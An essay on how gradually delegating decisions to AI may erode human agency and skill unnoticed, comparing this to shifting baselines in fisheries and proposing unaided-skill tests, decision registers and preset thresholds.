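AI has attracted more attention than almost any decline in nature. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In Diamond's version of Easter Island, people whose jobs depended on felling trees overrode the warnings, whereas many people whose jobs depend on AI are giving the warnings about it.

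Governments can also interrupt the use of AI, so at least for now they can reverse some steps in the loss of agency to it. Fortune (2026) reports that two of Anthropic's models were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls.

But people may know about a problem and still fail to stop it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among AI developers that progress may soon need to slow down, although any company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind its competitors. That situation is more like Andreou's polluted community than a fishery where people have forgotten how plentiful the fish once were.

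The letter is also about the speed of AI development. A company could keep to any agreed pace and still let AI decide more of its customers' complaints every year. People alarmed by powerful new systems may not worry about such decisions, just as a campaign for the baiji did not stop people from forgetting the paddlefish.

### Records that others can read

Software can record every action an AI agent takes and every approval a person gives, whereas nobody counted the halibut on the Dogger Bank in 1700. He and colleagues used software records to trace the fall in human review at one company month by month.

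Outsiders often cannot see such records. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access and the right to say when Anthropic had removed information. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Readers know METR's main conclusions and that evidence is missing, but they cannot check much of the reasoning. Future historians may have the same problem unless someone preserves the original records.

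Records also leave out whatever nobody measures. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that measures of what people and AI produce together cannot detect slow changes in what people learn. A hospital might have a complete log of its AI's diagnoses but no record of how well its doctors diagnose on their own.

### When delegation adds to agency

People may also be gaining agency, in which case they would have no loss to overlook. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which people kept some of the benefit of AI when they worked without it. Customer-support staff who had worked with an AI assistant remained somewhat more productive during outages. In another study, AI raised undergraduates' scores on tests taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain lasted at least a week.

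Other results in the same review suggest the opposite. In a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, AI improved the drafting of junior lawyers more than that of senior ones. On a later task without AI, however, having used it earlier gave the juniors no advantage on average, and the gains were concentrated among the seniors. Someone who looked only at the drafts written with AI would have been wrong about who had learned more.

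The gains that participants described to Beacock and colleagues were also mostly personal, such as getting tasks done, thinking clearly and handling relationships. They talked less often about influencing institutions. A woman might write a better tax appeal with a chatbot's help and still have less influence than before, because the tax office had become less willing to listen to appeals.

### No agreed unit

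Agency has no standard measure, unlike halibut landings, so it is harder to tell whether people are losing or gaining it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but only relative to whatever assessment someone chooses. It usefully describes what to assess, which is people's practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People can have that ability without supervising every action. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) calls defining agency, or what it means to preserve it, a significant theoretical challenge even in the simplest cases.

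An invented town shows why this matters. Suppose that its council uses three scores out of 100:

| Measure | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that a person makes | 100 | 60 |
| Decisions that residents can get a person to reconsider | 90 | 85 |
| Residents who feel in control of their dealings with the council | 60 | 75 |

If the three measures count equally, the agency score falls from 83 to 73. If the residents' feelings count for 60 per cent and the other two measures for 20 per cent each, the score stays at 74. A council that wanted to report good news could choose the second set of weights without falsifying anything, so an official baseline can shift even if all the records are kept.

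People need judgment to tell whether AI is doing a job well, and they may be losing that judgment. This further difficulty has no counterpart in fisheries, where the scales used to weigh the catch stay accurate as the fish disappear. Suppose that an AI makes 100 serious mistakes a year and a doctor catches 90 of them. A few years later it still makes 100, but the doctor is out of practice and catches only 70. Her records will show over a fifth fewer mistakes, and she may sincerely report that the AI has improved and needs less checking.

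No published study seems to have tested whether people come to see a loss of agency to AI as normal. Researchers would need to follow the same people for years, recording what they delegate to AI, testing what they can do without it, and asking repeatedly which decisions should stay with humans. Most of the studies Riva and colleagues reviewed lasted between a few minutes and a few weeks. To find out whether small steps matter, researchers would also need to give AI to some groups gradually and to others all at once.

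### Tests without AI

Some researchers propose regular tests of what people can do without AI. Riva and colleagues suggest checking whether staff can solve problems alone, apply their knowledge to new cases and spot errors without prompting from the AI. They ask whether an organization's teams would perform as well as before if the assistant stopped working for a week. A manager could find out by switching it off where doing so would put nobody at risk.

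People must take the first test before they start to rely on AI, or it will measure skills that have already declined. Newcomers who have always worked with AI have no earlier score for comparison, so their employer needs a fixed standard, such as the score that competent staff achieved before the AI arrived. Otherwise each new group will seem normal compared with the last, as in Pauly's account of fisheries scientists.

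Such tests also need to be fairly large. If staff answer 80 per cent of questions correctly at first and their true level later falls to 70 per cent, an organization needs about 290 answers in each round for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop. A team of 30 could supply that with ten questions each, but a single doctor's results would mean little. People may also do badly because losing a familiar tool annoys them. Riva and colleagues describe experiments with 1,222 people who solved fewer problems, and gave up more often, after losing an assistant they had used for only about ten minutes. Motivation may explain part of that, since ten minutes is a short time to lose a skill in. Testing people again after a few days without AI would help to separate lost motivation from lost skill.

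*Designing Against Deskilling* reports that learners left less of their thinking to AI when they received feedback on how they were using it, but this does not establish that they kept more skill. Riva and colleagues also mention interfaces that require a little extra effort before people can accept an AI's recommendation. These reduced overreliance, but users liked them less, so a company competing for customers has a reason to leave them out.

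### Records of who decides

An organization could also keep a register of its important decisions, recording who proposed and approved each one and whether anyone could still reverse it. To be useful, the register must distinguish real approval from a formality. An official who approves 400 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each. The register will list her as the approver every time, though the AI may in effect be deciding.

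Managers can check this by planting a known error in a small share of the cases and counting how many the officials catch. This would also help with the out-of-practice doctor, because someone would know how many errors were planted. But whoever plants them must be able to recognise a bad decision without help from the same AI.

METR's experience suggests that access to a record is as important as the record itself. A register that only the company can read helps the company remember how things were, but doesn't help the public. An outside auditor could at least confirm that the figures exist and publish totals, even when the details are confidential.

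### Limits set in advance

Setting a threshold in advance follows Quinn's advice to the self-torturer. Before buying an AI system, a hospital might decide to require its doctors to work regularly without AI if their unaided scores fall more than five points below their original level. Everyone would then compare current scores with the original ones instead of with last year's, and the hospital would have chosen its response before it came to depend on the system.

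The hospital would need to limit false alarms. If it tests every three months, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one in five years. Managers who saw several false alarms might learn to explain away a real alarm, much as NASA's engineers widened the range of damage they would accept. If the hospital ran a second, independent test after every failed one before acting, the chance of a false alarm in five years would fall to about 5 per cent.

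People can still change a threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Doing so quietly would be harder if the rules required a public explanation and the consent of someone who did not profit from the AI, such as a patients' representative. Competition is a harder problem, because a firm that sets aside time for unaided practice will have higher costs than its rivals that don't. Regulators could remove that disadvantage by applying the same rule to every firm, as airlines and hospitals already expect for other kinds of safety.

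These measures would mostly protect skills and control within organizations. To protect the public's influence over institutions, a government could set other limits, such as on how long a citizen waits for a person to review an automated decision and on how often that review changes the result. It could also require each office to do a delegated task itself for one week a year. An office that could not do so would have to restore its ability to do the work before delegating anything more.
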